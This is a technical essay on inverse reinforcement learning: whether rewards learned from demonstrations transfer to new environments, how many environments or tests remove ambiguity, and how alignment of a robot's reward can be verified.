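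Some researchers doubt that values are a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe earlier models that rank values in a strict order, so that a lower value counts only when the higher ones are tied. A weighted sum can imitate this when the choices are limited. If no detour on the commuter's map adds more than 30 minutes, a school weight worth 31 minutes has the same effect as an absolute rule against driving past the school. But if the only detour adds 40 minutes, the weighted sum favors driving past the school, which the rule forbids. No finite weight works for every map. A weighted sum may still be a good enough approximation for a particular task, but the weights then depend on the range of choices the designer had in mind.

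The forum post proposes measuring the number of dimensions directly. Researchers would ask people to make many comparisons between value-related options, and see how well a model predicts their later answers as the number of comparisons grows. According to the post, if values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should improve little after roughly 150 comparisons. That result would be good evidence that a person's answers depend on few weights, given the features the model already had. It wouldn't measure how much data it took to learn those features. The test could also miss weights that matter only in unusual situations, because a comparison gives no information about the weight of a feature that is the same in both options.

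## Does a reward taught in one environment hold in another?

A reward that fits every demonstration in one environment can still lead to the wrong behaviour in another. Demonstrations only settle the choices that arise in the environment where the teacher gives them. A new layout can present a choice that depends on a part of the reward that the demonstrations didn't determine.

### A longer way round

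Suppose each white cell in the six-cell grid carries a penalty of 1 and the grey cell's true penalty is 10. The demonstrations show only that the grey penalty is at least 2.539, so a learner's estimate of 3 would fit all of them. With that estimate, the learner also makes the same move as the teacher in every cell.

Now add two rows to the bottom of the grid and wall off the middle cells of the second and third rows. From the top right, the way round goes down three cells, left two and up three. Counting the start and the exit, it takes nine cells instead of five. If g is the cost of the grey cell and the discount factor is still 0.9, the two routes cost:

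- way round: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9⁸ = 6.13
- through grey: 1 + 0.9g + 0.81 = 1.81 + 0.9g

Crossing is best whenever g is less than about 4.80. The robot's estimate of g is 3, which gives the crossing a total penalty of 4.51, so it drives through. Under the true reward, where g is 10, the crossing's penalty is 10.81, compared with 6.13 for the way round. The robot recognises both colours, has the new map and plans correctly, so only its weight on grey is wrong. More demonstrations on the old grid wouldn't have corrected that weight, because penalties of 3 and 10 produce the same moves there.

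A learner that had settled on 5 would choose correctly here, but would choose wrongly if the way round took eleven cells, because the threshold would then rise to 5.61. The teacher would never make this crossing, however long the way round, because moving over white cells forever brings a total penalty of only 10. On the small grid, a moderate dislike therefore looks the same as what amounts to an absolute prohibition.

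### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish differences between rewards that never matter from those that another environment could expose. They call the first kind "representational" because it concerns only how we write the reward down. Multiplying every score by the same positive number only changes the units, like switching from dollars to cents. Adding the same constant to every state's score gives the agent a fixed amount that no decision affects.

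The constant has to apply to every state, including those after the task ends. If we add 1 point to each cell of the grid but nothing after the exit, the robot no longer loses points on white cells and has no reason to leave. Its behaviour stays the same if it also gets the extra point at every step after leaving.

Amin and Singh prove that two rewards that assign a score to each state are equivalent in every environment exactly when they differ only by a positive scale and a constant shift. We can check this by rescaling each reward so that its best state scores 1 and its worst scores 0. In the grid, the true scores are 0 after the exit, −1 for white and −10 for grey, which become 1, 0.9 and 0. The learner's scores of 0, −1 and −3 become 1, 0.67 and 0. These don't match, so in some environment the best behavior under the learner's reward differs from the best behavior under the true one.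 A learner with scores of 0, −2 and −20 would behave correctly everywhere, because those scores also become 1, 0.9 and 0.

Belonging to the same consistent reward set is a much weaker condition, since it requires only that one policy be optimal in one environment. On the six-cell grid, this set is a wedge of about 21 degrees, or 6% of the directions in which the two weights could point, so the demonstrations have ruled out 94% of them. But the remaining 6% includes the rewards of someone who would cross the grey cell to save four steps and of someone who never would.

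Amin and Singh call this second kind of ambiguity "experimental", because a further experiment could reduce it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is worth a little too, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. The learner can't tell which from this maze. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, the learner finds out that y is rewarding and roughly how it compares with x.

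Amin and Singh also tested how accurately a learner could infer rewards from a single maze. Each maze was a 10 by 10 grid in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the agent's complete policy in one maze and used a standard rule to choose among the rewards that fitted it. They tried 100 random mazes and ten settings of the rule. Even with the best combination, the learner's largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points.

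The all-zero reward still fits whatever the learner sees, no matter how many environments are used. Amin and Singh handle this by requiring an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward isn't constant.

### Weights that leave no trace

In some environments, no feedback of any kind can reveal a particular weight. Suppose the commuter loses 1 point for each minute on the road and 6 for passing a school, and every route through their town passes exactly one school, so the routes differ only in minutes. Even if the commuter ranked every pair of routes, the learner would learn nothing about the school penalty. If it guesses a penalty of 3, it will still choose the best routes in this town. But suppose the commuter moves to a town with an 8-minute route past a school and a 12-minute detour that avoids it. The commuter prefers the detour, which loses 12 points instead of 14, but the learner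 chooses the school route because it calculates a loss of only 11.

Larian and colleagues prove the general version for linear rewards. For any two trajectories, the feature difference Δ is the feature count of one minus that of the other. Let V₁ contain every direction that can be built by adding and scaling feature differences from the first environment, and let V₂ be the same for the second. The theorem says that if V₂ contains a direction that V₁ lacks, some wrong reward agrees with all possible feedback in the first environment but conflicts with feedback in the second. The proof constructs one from the true weights w*:

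1. Take a direction in V₂ that isn't in V₁, and subtract the part of it that lies in V₁. What remains, u, is at right angles to every feature difference in the first environment, so u·Δ = 0 for all of them.

2. Add a multiple of u to the true weights. Since (w* + εu)·Δ = w*·Δ, every comparison in the first environment comes out as before, whatever the size of ε.

3. In the second environment, find two trajectories whose feature difference Δ′, the better minus the worse, has u·Δ′ ≠ 0. Choose the sign of u that makes this product negative. Once ε exceeds w*·Δ′ / |u·Δ′|, the new weights rank the two trajectories the wrong way round.

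For the commuter, u changes only the school weight. The detour takes four more minutes and passes one fewer school, so w*·Δ′ is −4 + 6 = 2, and the learner wrongly prefers the faster route if it underestimates the school penalty by more than 2 points. This mistake changes the route, but the theorem guarantees only that the learner ranks two trajectories wrongly. If both are so bad that the robot would never choose them, it might still behave correctly.

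The six-cell grid doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The robot can spend more or less time on white cells by bumping into walls, and it can cross the grey cell or avoid it, so feature differences cover both weights and V₁ already contains every direction. Yet the demonstrations are consistent with any penalty for the grey cell from 2.539 upwards. Feedback can bound a weight that affects some comparison, but the bound may be very loose. Any finite list of strict preferences leaves some room around the true weights, because a small enough change in the weights won't reverse any of those preferences.

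To see how common such ambiguity is, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a grid with two rows and three columns, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five, with the exit placed at random. They then computed the rewards that fit all the optimal demonstrations in each layout. These rewards formed a thin wedge in some layouts and a much larger one in others, typically those with more grey cells. They don't count how many layouts were ambiguous or test the remaining rewards in other environments.

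This is better evidence for the looser kind of ambiguity in the six-cell grid than for their conclusion that the theorem describes typical cases. In most such grids, a robot can linger on white cells or on grey ones, so both weights affect some comparison and the theorem's condition fails. The wedges vary because decisions are closer in some layouts than in others.

In one pair of layouts, the rewards that fit the first were a strict subset of those that fit the second. A reward taught using only the first layout would also have worked in the second, but one taught using only the second could have failed in the first. A teacher who can choose the environment may therefore gain more from that choice than from extra demonstrations.

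### What unlimited data can separate

The amount of ambiguity also depends on the kind of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards a learner could never tell apart, even with infinite data from a fixed environment. The rewards they consider can be nonlinear, and because these rewards can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, there are more ways for two of them to look the same.

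One of these is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the Φ of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so it cancels. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. Another is to redistribute reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

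| Unlimited data | Differences the learner can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the optimal actions unchanged |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational teacher | Potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes |
| Error-free rankings of whole trajectories | At least scale, some potential shaping, and rewards in places nobody can reach |
| Rankings of trajectory fragments with Boltzmann errors | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

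In the last row, rankings with errors reveal more than rankings without them. As with the commuter who sometimes forgets to avoid the school, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference in value, while an error-free ranking reveals only the order. This advantage disappears if the errors follow some other pattern, and measuring their frequency requires repeating each comparison many times.

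Ranking trajectories may not give a robot enough information to choose well, even in the environment where the teacher ranked them. Suppose a person prefers trajectory A to B and B to C, and the robot must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The right choice depends on how much better A is than B, which the ranking doesn't show. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these other kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment.

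A teacher's policy is no longer good enough once the transition rules change. For the first two kinds of data in the table, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different outcome probabilities in the new environment, the data place no limit on its expected reward there. For any value, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. This result doesn't cover the fragment rankings in the last row, which can compare the possible outcomes of a single action. Those rankings still leave part of the reward function undetermined, but this matters only if the new environment allows transitions that were impossible in the old one.

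Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right ends up directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. A second reward gives −1 for a move directly right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Going right earns an average of 1 point under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Going left averages −1 under both, and going up or down averages 0. The agent's behaviour on the slippery floor therefore can't show which reward it has. On a dry floor, where the agent always goes where it intends, it would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

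This result requires a reward that can vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, as it does in the six-cell grid, there is nothing to redistribute. A designer can remove the ambiguity by restricting rewards to this form, but this is safe only if the person's values fit the restriction. Somebody who dislikes collisions may care about the outcome of a manoeuvre rather than the manoeuvre itself.

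The discount factor can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.90 per step. Add 900 points for reaching the halfway point and subtract 1,000 for the step after it. The loss arrives one step later, so it is discounted to 900 and cancels the gain. A system that uses the same reward but a discount factor of 0.91 values the loss at 910, so stopping looks 10 points worse than it should, which can reverse a decision that favored stopping by less than 10 points.

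Skalse and Abate prove that when a learner infers the reward from a policy, any mismatch, however slight, allows the worst possible error on their measure of the distance between rewards. The worst cases need very large amounts that almost cancel, such as the 900 and 1,000 here. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose one, but because of that preference rather than anything in the data.

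### Two teachers and the opposite reward

Observing the same values in a second environment can in principle remove much of this ambiguity, but with limited data it may remove almost none. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two rooms. The reward is one point for each step spent in room 1 and nothing for room 0. Two experts share this reward but act in different environments. Each also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes them vary their choices when little is at stake.

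The first expert ends up in room 0 with a probability of 75% whatever it does, so it picks its two actions equally often. The second ends up there with a probability of 25%, except that one action available in room 0 raises this by a small amount, β. If the learner infers exactly the opposite reward, under which each step in room 1 loses a point, the first expert's behaviour is optimal under the inferred reward. The second expert's is nearly optimal, and the shortfall approaches zero as β does.

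Given both exact policies, the learner could reject the opposite reward for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, the second expert chooses the action that favours room 0 about 49.8% of the time, compared with about 50.2% for an expert with the opposite reward. The learner would need to observe roughly 200,000 choices in that room to tell these apart with 98% confidence.

The mistake hurts performance in a third environment, where an agent in room 0 always moves to room 1 and can then stay or leave. With the true reward, the agent stays about 66% of the time at each step. With the opposite reward, the learner tries to avoid the room that both experts wanted to be in, and stays about 36% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the total discounted loss at about 4.81, although working through the example as they state it gives about 1.1.

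The example is extreme because neither expert had much influence over where it went. People also reveal little about their values when nothing they do makes much difference. A second environment helps to the extent that it gives the teacher different choices, with enough at stake to affect what the teacher does.

### When imitation is enough

A robot that only has to act as the teacher would may not need the true reward. Skalse and Abate accept this for imitation learning, where inferred preferences need not match the person's real intentions as long as they help the robot copy the behaviour. They also prove that the remaining ambiguity about the reward makes no difference in one important case. If the teacher really is Boltzmann-rational and the environment stays the same, any reward that fits the teacher's full policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

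With an optimal teacher the guarantee is weaker, because the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward but may rank other policies differently. Even in the original environment, after perfect demonstrations, this can lead a robot to choose badly if it can't find or carry out the best plan. Suppose the best detour the robot finds in the original six-cell grid has one wasted step, for a total penalty of 4.69. The learner that estimates the grey cell's penalty at 3 expects a total of 4.51 for crossing, so it crosses. The true total for crossing is 10.81, so the teacher would have much preferred the detour.

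The learner may also know little about states that the teacher never visits. Skalse and colleagues show that when the learner sees only optimal trajectories and shares no list of features with the teacher, the rewards in those states can be almost anything. The main limit is that going there can't look better than what the teacher did. A robot that strays into such a state can't reliably tell what the teacher would do next.

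If the robot only imitates, there is also much less reason to infer a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the usual argument for IRL is that a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does and transfers better. They ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. A reward is still useful within a single environment because it lets the robot work out the right action on squares nobody demonstrated, as it did on Brown and Niekum's 9 by 9 grids.

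Deployment may resemble teaching without being identical to it. For this case, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one expert carries over to nearby transition rules, provided that the rewards have limited size and the expert's behaviour includes some randomness. Leaving aside the error from imperfect learning, the loss is at most

2D² sin²(θ) / η.

D is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner considers, and η depends on the discount factor and on how strongly the expert favours randomness. The angle θ is zero when the transition rules are the same and small when they are close. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's worst case, which relies on huge amounts that almost cancel, because limiting the size of rewards rules those out.

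The guarantee is weak in practice. In a problem with ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, a randomness bonus of strength 1, and rewards whose sizes add up to at most 1, D is 2 and η is at most 0.001. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 per step then requires an angle of about a fifth of a degree. Real losses could be much smaller, since the formula covers the worst case.

For linear rewards, a new environment is safe if every reward that fits the teacher's policy in the old environment also fits the teacher's policy in the new one. The learner will then find the teacher's behaviour optimal there too, wherever its weights lie in the set, though rewards on the edge of the set can also allow bad behaviour. Safety therefore depends on which decisions the new environment poses, not on how similar it looks. A much larger grid is safe for the learner that puts grey at 3, as long as it can always avoid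 grey cells by taking at most two extra steps. But blocking the middle cell in the bottom row of the original grid makes this learner fail, because it closes the detour. The teacher would then rather stay on white cells forever, for a penalty of 10, than cross for a penalty of 10.81, while the learner would cross at once.

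## How many environments would remove the ambiguity?

A demonstration on the blocked grid, where the learner fails, could have corrected its error. If the teacher starts at the top right of that grid and stays on white cells, the learner can infer that the grey penalty is at least 9.1, whereas the original grid only shows that it is at least 2.539. The number of environments needed to remove the remaining ambiguity depends mostly on who chooses them, and on how much of the person's behaviour the learner sees in each.

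### Searching every state at once

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that acts for the same person in many tasks. The reward has two parts. One belongs to the person and never changes, such as a driver's wish to be courteous. The other is a task reward that the learner knows, such as points for parallel parking. A car that pursued only the task reward might park neatly but block in the cars beside it. The person acts on the sum of the two parts, and the learner has to work out the unchanging one.

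If the learner can design the tasks, it can narrow down the person's values by binary search. Suppose the person's score for being at home is 0 and their scores for all other places lie between −1 and 1. In each of those places, the person can either stay for good or go home for good. The task reward adds a bonus or penalty for staying, which the learner sets separately for each place. If the person stays, their own score for that place plus this adjustment is at least 0. If they go home, the sum is at most 0. The learner sets the adjustment to the negative of the midpoint of the score's remaining range, so either choice halves that range.

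Suppose the person's true scores are 0.6 for the library and −0.3 for the bus station.

| Task | Library: adjustment and choice | Library's score is between | Bus station: adjustment and choice | Bus station's score is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, stays | 0 and 1 | 0, leaves | −1 and 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, stays | 0.5 and 1 | +0.5, stays | −0.5 and 0 |
| 3 | −0.75, leaves | 0.5 and 0.75 | +0.25, leaves | −0.5 and −0.25 |

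After n tasks, the midpoint of each range is within 1/2ⁿ of the true score. Seven tasks are therefore enough to learn every score to within 0.01, and ten to within 0.001. In general, the number of demonstrations grows as O(log(1/ε)), where ε is the permitted error.

The number of places doesn't affect this count, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in every place. With 100 places besides home, seven demonstrations contain 700 choices. If the person showed one trajectory at a time, the learner would need 700 trajectories, or 70,000 with 10,000 places, even if it could pick where each one started.

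The learner also has extraordinary control over the tasks, because it must be able to offer the person a real choice between staying and leaving in every state, including states that nobody should be put in. The person has to treat a bonus of 0.5 as worth exactly 0.5 on the scale of their own values. Because only the task reward changes, the whole search takes place in a single environment that the learner has built for the purpose.

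An earlier algorithm by Amin and Singh uses no task rewards and changes only the transition rules. It first finds the best and worst states through knockout rounds in which the person chooses between pairs of states. Then, in every other state, it offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. States are scored from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the learner can halve the range of possible scores for each state by adjusting the odds. With 100 states, about 14 experiments find the two extremes and 6 more place every other state to within 0.01. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to imagine that a learner could change a person's environment so freely.

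### Learning from mistakes

A robot that works for someone usually can't choose its tasks or their order. Amin and colleagues give the example of a day that includes getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with coworkers. For each task, the robot proposes a policy. If its reward would be more than ε below that of the best policy, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy. The tasks can arrive in any order, including the worst one for the robot.

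No algorithm is guaranteed to identify the reward under these conditions, since the same task might come up every day. If it does, the robot can copy what the person showed it on the first day. The aim is therefore to limit the number of mistakes, and a difference between two rewards causes no mistakes if it never affects a task.

The robot tracks which weights could still be right. It represents them as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension per weight, and acts on the weights at the centre.

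1. When the robot makes a mistake, the person's behaviour is better than the robot's by more than ε under the true weights. Under the central weights it was no better, or the robot would have chosen it.

2. The comparison is linear in the weights, so a flat boundary through the centre separates weights that favour the person's behaviour from weights that favour the robot's. The true weights are on the person's side, and the robot discards the other half.

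3. The robot draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half. This lets some discarded weights back in, but the volume still falls by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of weights.

4. Weights that are all within ε/2 of the true ones survive every cut, because they can't reverse a difference larger than ε. The volume therefore can't fall below a certain minimum.

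The starting volume, the minimum and the reduction per mistake together limit the number of mistakes to

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε),

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). The factor of d² arises because the cuts become less effective as weights are added. With 10 weights, each mistake is sure to remove at least 4.4% of the volume, but with 1,000 weights only 0.05%.

Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets the task reward so that, given everything the robot has seen, the two options are equally likely to be better. The robot can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. Each round of d questions halves the uncertainty about every weight, and the adversary can continue for about log(1/ε) rounds. The learner that designed its own tasks avoided the factor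 of d by asking about every state in a single demonstration.

The table gives both limits for a permitted loss of 0.1, when the person's own reward averages between −1 and 1 per step.

| Weights | Most mistakes the ellipsoid method can make | Mistakes that any method must expect in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,070 | at least 5 |
| 1,000 | about 14 million | at least 500 |

The gap is wide, and most sequences of tasks are easier than the adversary's. A robot with 1,000 weights might therefore make far fewer than 14 million mistakes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

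A limit on the number of mistakes does not restrict when they happen or how bad they are. A robot could go through a million ordinary tasks without error and then make its next mistake in an emergency. The method also counts a loss just above ε and a disaster as one mistake each. If some value matters only in rare and dangerous situations, the robot may learn about it only by violating it.

The person also has to judge every policy the robot proposes. Amin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a yes or no is enough, and that a fault the person fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This defense is reasonable for a badly parked car, which the owner can see, but much less so for harm that appears later or affects somebody else.

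### When the person shows only trajectories

So far, the person has demonstrated complete policies, or at least how often an optimal policy visits each state. More realistically, the robot would carry out the task once, and the person would respond with one trajectory of their own. Amin and colleagues extend the mistake bound to this case, but they have to change the procedure in three ways.

The person checks each of the robot's actions and counts it as a mistake if it is more than ε worse than the best action in that state. They can't judge the policy by the result of a single run, because a run can go well or badly by chance.

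They then start their demonstration from the state where the robot went wrong, because from the usual starting point they might never reach that state, and the demonstration might have nothing to do with the mistake. For example, a driver who would never have entered a narrow alley can't show how to get out of it by starting from home.

Finally, chance also affects the person's trajectory, so the robot can't safely discard half of its ellipsoid after a single demonstration. It collects a batch of mistakes and cuts according to the average. The required batch size grows roughly with 1/ε², so a tolerance ten times stricter needs batches about 100 times as large. The total number of mistakes is then on the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. (Where actions have predictable results, one trajectory shows exactly what the optimal policy does from that state, so the batches shouldn't be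 necessary.)

### Choosing from a fixed set of environments

A more practical option, between designing every task and accepting whatever comes, is to let the learner ask for demonstrations in whichever available environment it would learn most from. For example, a robotics laboratory can change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, and a driving simulator can change the condition of the road.

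Amin and Singh tested this on the 10 by 10 mazes, where a single maze had left errors of more than 5 points. In each round, their algorithm sampled ten mazes and chose the one that would rule out the most rewards if the agent gave its least informative response. After 25 rounds, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27 points. Choosing mazes at random left an error of 0.97 at best, a level the algorithm reached after 16 rounds. The learner saw the complete policy in each round, so it saw 2,500 actions over the 25 rounds.

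In theory, two environments can be enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers a Boltzmann-rational teacher whose amount of randomness is known. The argument is partly based on counting. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 scores to find, one for each action in each state. The teacher's policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 300 numbers, which leaves 100 unknowns. The teacher's policy in a second environment adds another 300 numbers. If the transition rules differ enough between the environments, the two policies determine everything except a constant added to every score. The paper also shows that observing the same teacher with two different discount factors can achieve this.

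This result assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of every action in every state. When the learner has to estimate these probabilities from limited data, a second environment may help very little, as the two-room example showed.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) addresses limited data. Its learner first requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it asks for demonstrations in the environment where they would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward weights, provided that those weights affect behaviour there. After n rounds, the learner's loss in the available environment where it does worst is at most proportional to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The learner matched the results of other methods with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations.

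The 1/n rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. But it applies only after the opening phase, and the guarantee requires a longer opening phase when there are more environments. Villin and colleagues found that a much shorter one was enough in practice. They assume a linear reward, known features and a known level of randomness in the teacher's choices. If the assumed level of randomness is wrong, the guarantee includes an extra error that more demonstrations don't remove.

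Some rewards can't be told apart however many environments the learner tries. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the reward can't be fully identified from any number of experts when part of the state is beyond their control. For example, a farmer may love sunshine for its own sake, but no action on any farm changes the weather, so the farmer's behaviour can't reveal that preference. A robot that runs the farm doesn't need this information, but a system that could alter the weather would, and it couldn't get it from farmers' demonstrations.

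### A teacher who picks the environments

A teacher who knows the reward can choose both the environments and the feedback to give in them. Larian and colleagues developed an algorithm for this called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), which extends SCOT to several environments.

1. List every constraint on the weights that feedback in any of the training environments could supply.

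2. Pick the environment that could supply the most missing constraints, and repeat until the chosen environments can cover the whole list.

3. Within those environments, pick pieces of feedback in the same way, as SCOT does with demonstrations.

The algorithm first keeps the number of environments low, then the number of demonstrations. This makes sense if setting up an environment takes more work than giving another demonstration in it.

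Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two domains, with 50 environments in each. The first was a set of 6 by 6 grid worlds. In the second, a robot had to reach a goal without touching lava, and its reward had four features: distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava, and a small cost per step. They held out 10 of the 50 environments for testing and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. As a baseline, they spread the same amount of feedback randomly over the training environments. The table gives the average number of environments each method used.

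| Feedback | Grid worlds: HSCOT | Grid worlds: random | Lava worlds: HSCOT | Lava worlds: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated trajectories | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Robots taught by HSCOT had zero regret in the held-out grid worlds, meaning that they earned as much reward as the best possible policy, and close to zero regret in the held-out lava worlds. Random teaching left more regret in both domains, even though it used slightly more environments than HSCOT. Its problem was therefore poorly chosen environments and feedback, not a lack of variety.

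The robot also seems to have received very little feedback. If random teaching draws each demonstration from a random environment, using 5.2 different grid worlds implies only five or six demonstrations in total. This is the most encouraging result so far for teaching a reward that transfers, because it involves new environments that the robot has never seen, whereas earlier experiments used a single environment.

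The result also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the reward is linear in features the teacher and learner share, and that the training and test environments come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the teacher makes no errors and knows both the true weights and how every training environment works. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments to future work.

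The last of these assumptions is a major reason for the zero regret. If detours are short in the training layouts, they will probably be short in the held-out ones too, and a robot that underestimates the grey penalty may never face a long one. The 10 seeds and 10 held-out grids give 100 test environments. Even if these were independent, 100 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and the rate could be much higher in other kinds of environment.

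### Checking instead of teaching

Checking whether a robot has the right reward can take fewer environments than teaching it that reward. Brown and colleagues prove that two are enough to check a rational robot for every environment with the same states, to within a chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that the tester knows the reward they assign to each state, can build any environment, and can see the robot's whole policy in it.

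The test uses the same gambles as Amin and Singh's search. The tester rescales their own scores so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In every other state, the robot can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. If the robot stays, the state is worth at least α on the robot's own scale, and if it gambles, the state is worth at most α.

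Suppose the tester scores a state at 0.6, with a margin of 0.05. In one environment the gamble has a 55% chance of success, so the robot should stay. In the other it has a 65% chance, so the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must score the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If it scored the state at 0.7, it would stay in both environments and fail the test. The tester sets the odds separately for each state, so the two environments test every state at once.

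A search takes longer because the learner has to keep narrowing the range. The tester already knows the right score and needs only one gamble on each side of it, just as the pharmacologist's teacher needs only two doses to show the cut-off.

The result extends to other environments because small errors in the scores cause only a limited loss. If the robot's score for each state is within m of the tester's, the two disagree about the total value of any plan by at most m/(1 − γ). The robot could overrate its own plan and underrate the best plan by this amount, so it loses at most 2m/(1 − γ). With a margin m of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 1 point out of a possible 10. Limiting the loss to 0.1 would require a margin of 0.005.

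The proof overlooks the all-zero reward. A robot with this reward could pass both tests by chance and then behave arbitrarily elsewhere. The tester can prevent this by requiring the robot to report ties.

Setting up just two environments also takes a lot of work. With 100 states, the two environments contain 196 choices, and the tester has to supply a number for every state. Somebody who can't put their values into numbers can't set the odds. The guarantee doesn't cover states that the tester left out.

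### Tests for robots that can't explain themselves

The proof depends on the robot being rational, because rationality links its choices in the test to its choices elsewhere. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of questions can establish exact alignment if the tester can only watch what the robot does. For example, a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing badly each time has about a 90% chance of answering all 100 questions in a test correctly.

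They therefore tried three quicker tests. In each, they asked the robot what it would do in selected states of one environment. They ran the tests on random grids, using misaligned robots with randomly drawn rewards.

- One test asks about critical states, where the best action is much better than the average action. Many of these questions are redundant, and their number grows with the size of the grid even if the reward is no more complicated.
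- Another asks about the states along the trajectories that SCOT would use for teaching. It was the most accurate of the three, although it occasionally passed a misaligned robot.
- The shortest asks about one state for each half-space constraint that the others don't already imply. It passed misaligned robots more often than the SCOT test did.

All three can pass a misaligned robot because a robot can choose the correct action without satisfying the constraint. It may be indifferent, or it may have chosen the action for a different reason.

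The driving test is for a tester who can't write down their reward. The robot compares pairs of trajectories, which an algorithm selects from pairs the tester has already compared. The algorithm removes repeated questions, then those where the two trajectories seem almost equally good to the tester, and finally those whose answers follow from the rest. The six-question test that classified every robot correctly came from 100 comparisons by a simulated person. Collecting more than 50 comparisons generally improved accuracy very little.

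A person would therefore have to make as many as 100 comparisons to produce a six-question test, but could then use it on any number of robots. The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because the robots didn't have to drive. Brown and colleagues counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000, so the six questions only predicted the answers to a longer questionnaire.

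The 72% accuracy with real human preferences came from the best of the tolerance settings that Brown and colleagues tried. They chose the robots so that about half were aligned, which means guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The preferences were the researchers' own, which probably made the task easier than it would be with members of the public.

Even the 72% is uncertain, because nobody knew for sure which robots were aligned. Brown and colleagues computed an optimal trajectory for each robot's reward and labelled the robot as aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, since it doesn't show what the robot would do in situations a reasonable driver rarely gets into.

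## Do pretrained models need fewer examples?

A pretrained model can need far fewer examples, as long as it is already more likely to learn the intended values than other patterns that fit the same data. Researchers have used small data sets to change language models' behaviour on subjects well outside the training examples, with both good and bad results. The number of examples needed depends largely on the model's existing tendencies, which a teacher rarely knows.

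### A learner with favourites

The learner in the classical definition doesn't prefer any hypothesis over another, so the teacher has to rule out every rival to the target. *Preference-based Teaching* studies a learner that ranks the hypotheses in advance and always picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The teacher knows the ranking and only has to rule out rivals that rank above the target or aren't ranked against it, because the learner would never choose a lower-ranked rival over the target. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest hypothesis under the best possible ranking.

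Take the factory again, with ten machines of which at most one is faulty.

| Where the learner ranks "none is faulty" | Examples to teach "none is faulty" | Examples to teach "machine 7 is faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the rest | 10 | 1 |
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Last | 10 | 1 |

A learner that assumes no machine is faulty until it sees a faulty one needs at most one example, while the classical learner needs ten. It doesn't have to guess why the teacher chose that example, so it avoids the errors a learner makes when it wrongly assumes the teacher is choosing examples to help it. But if there is a faulty machine, the learner will go on believing there isn't until someone shows it that machine.

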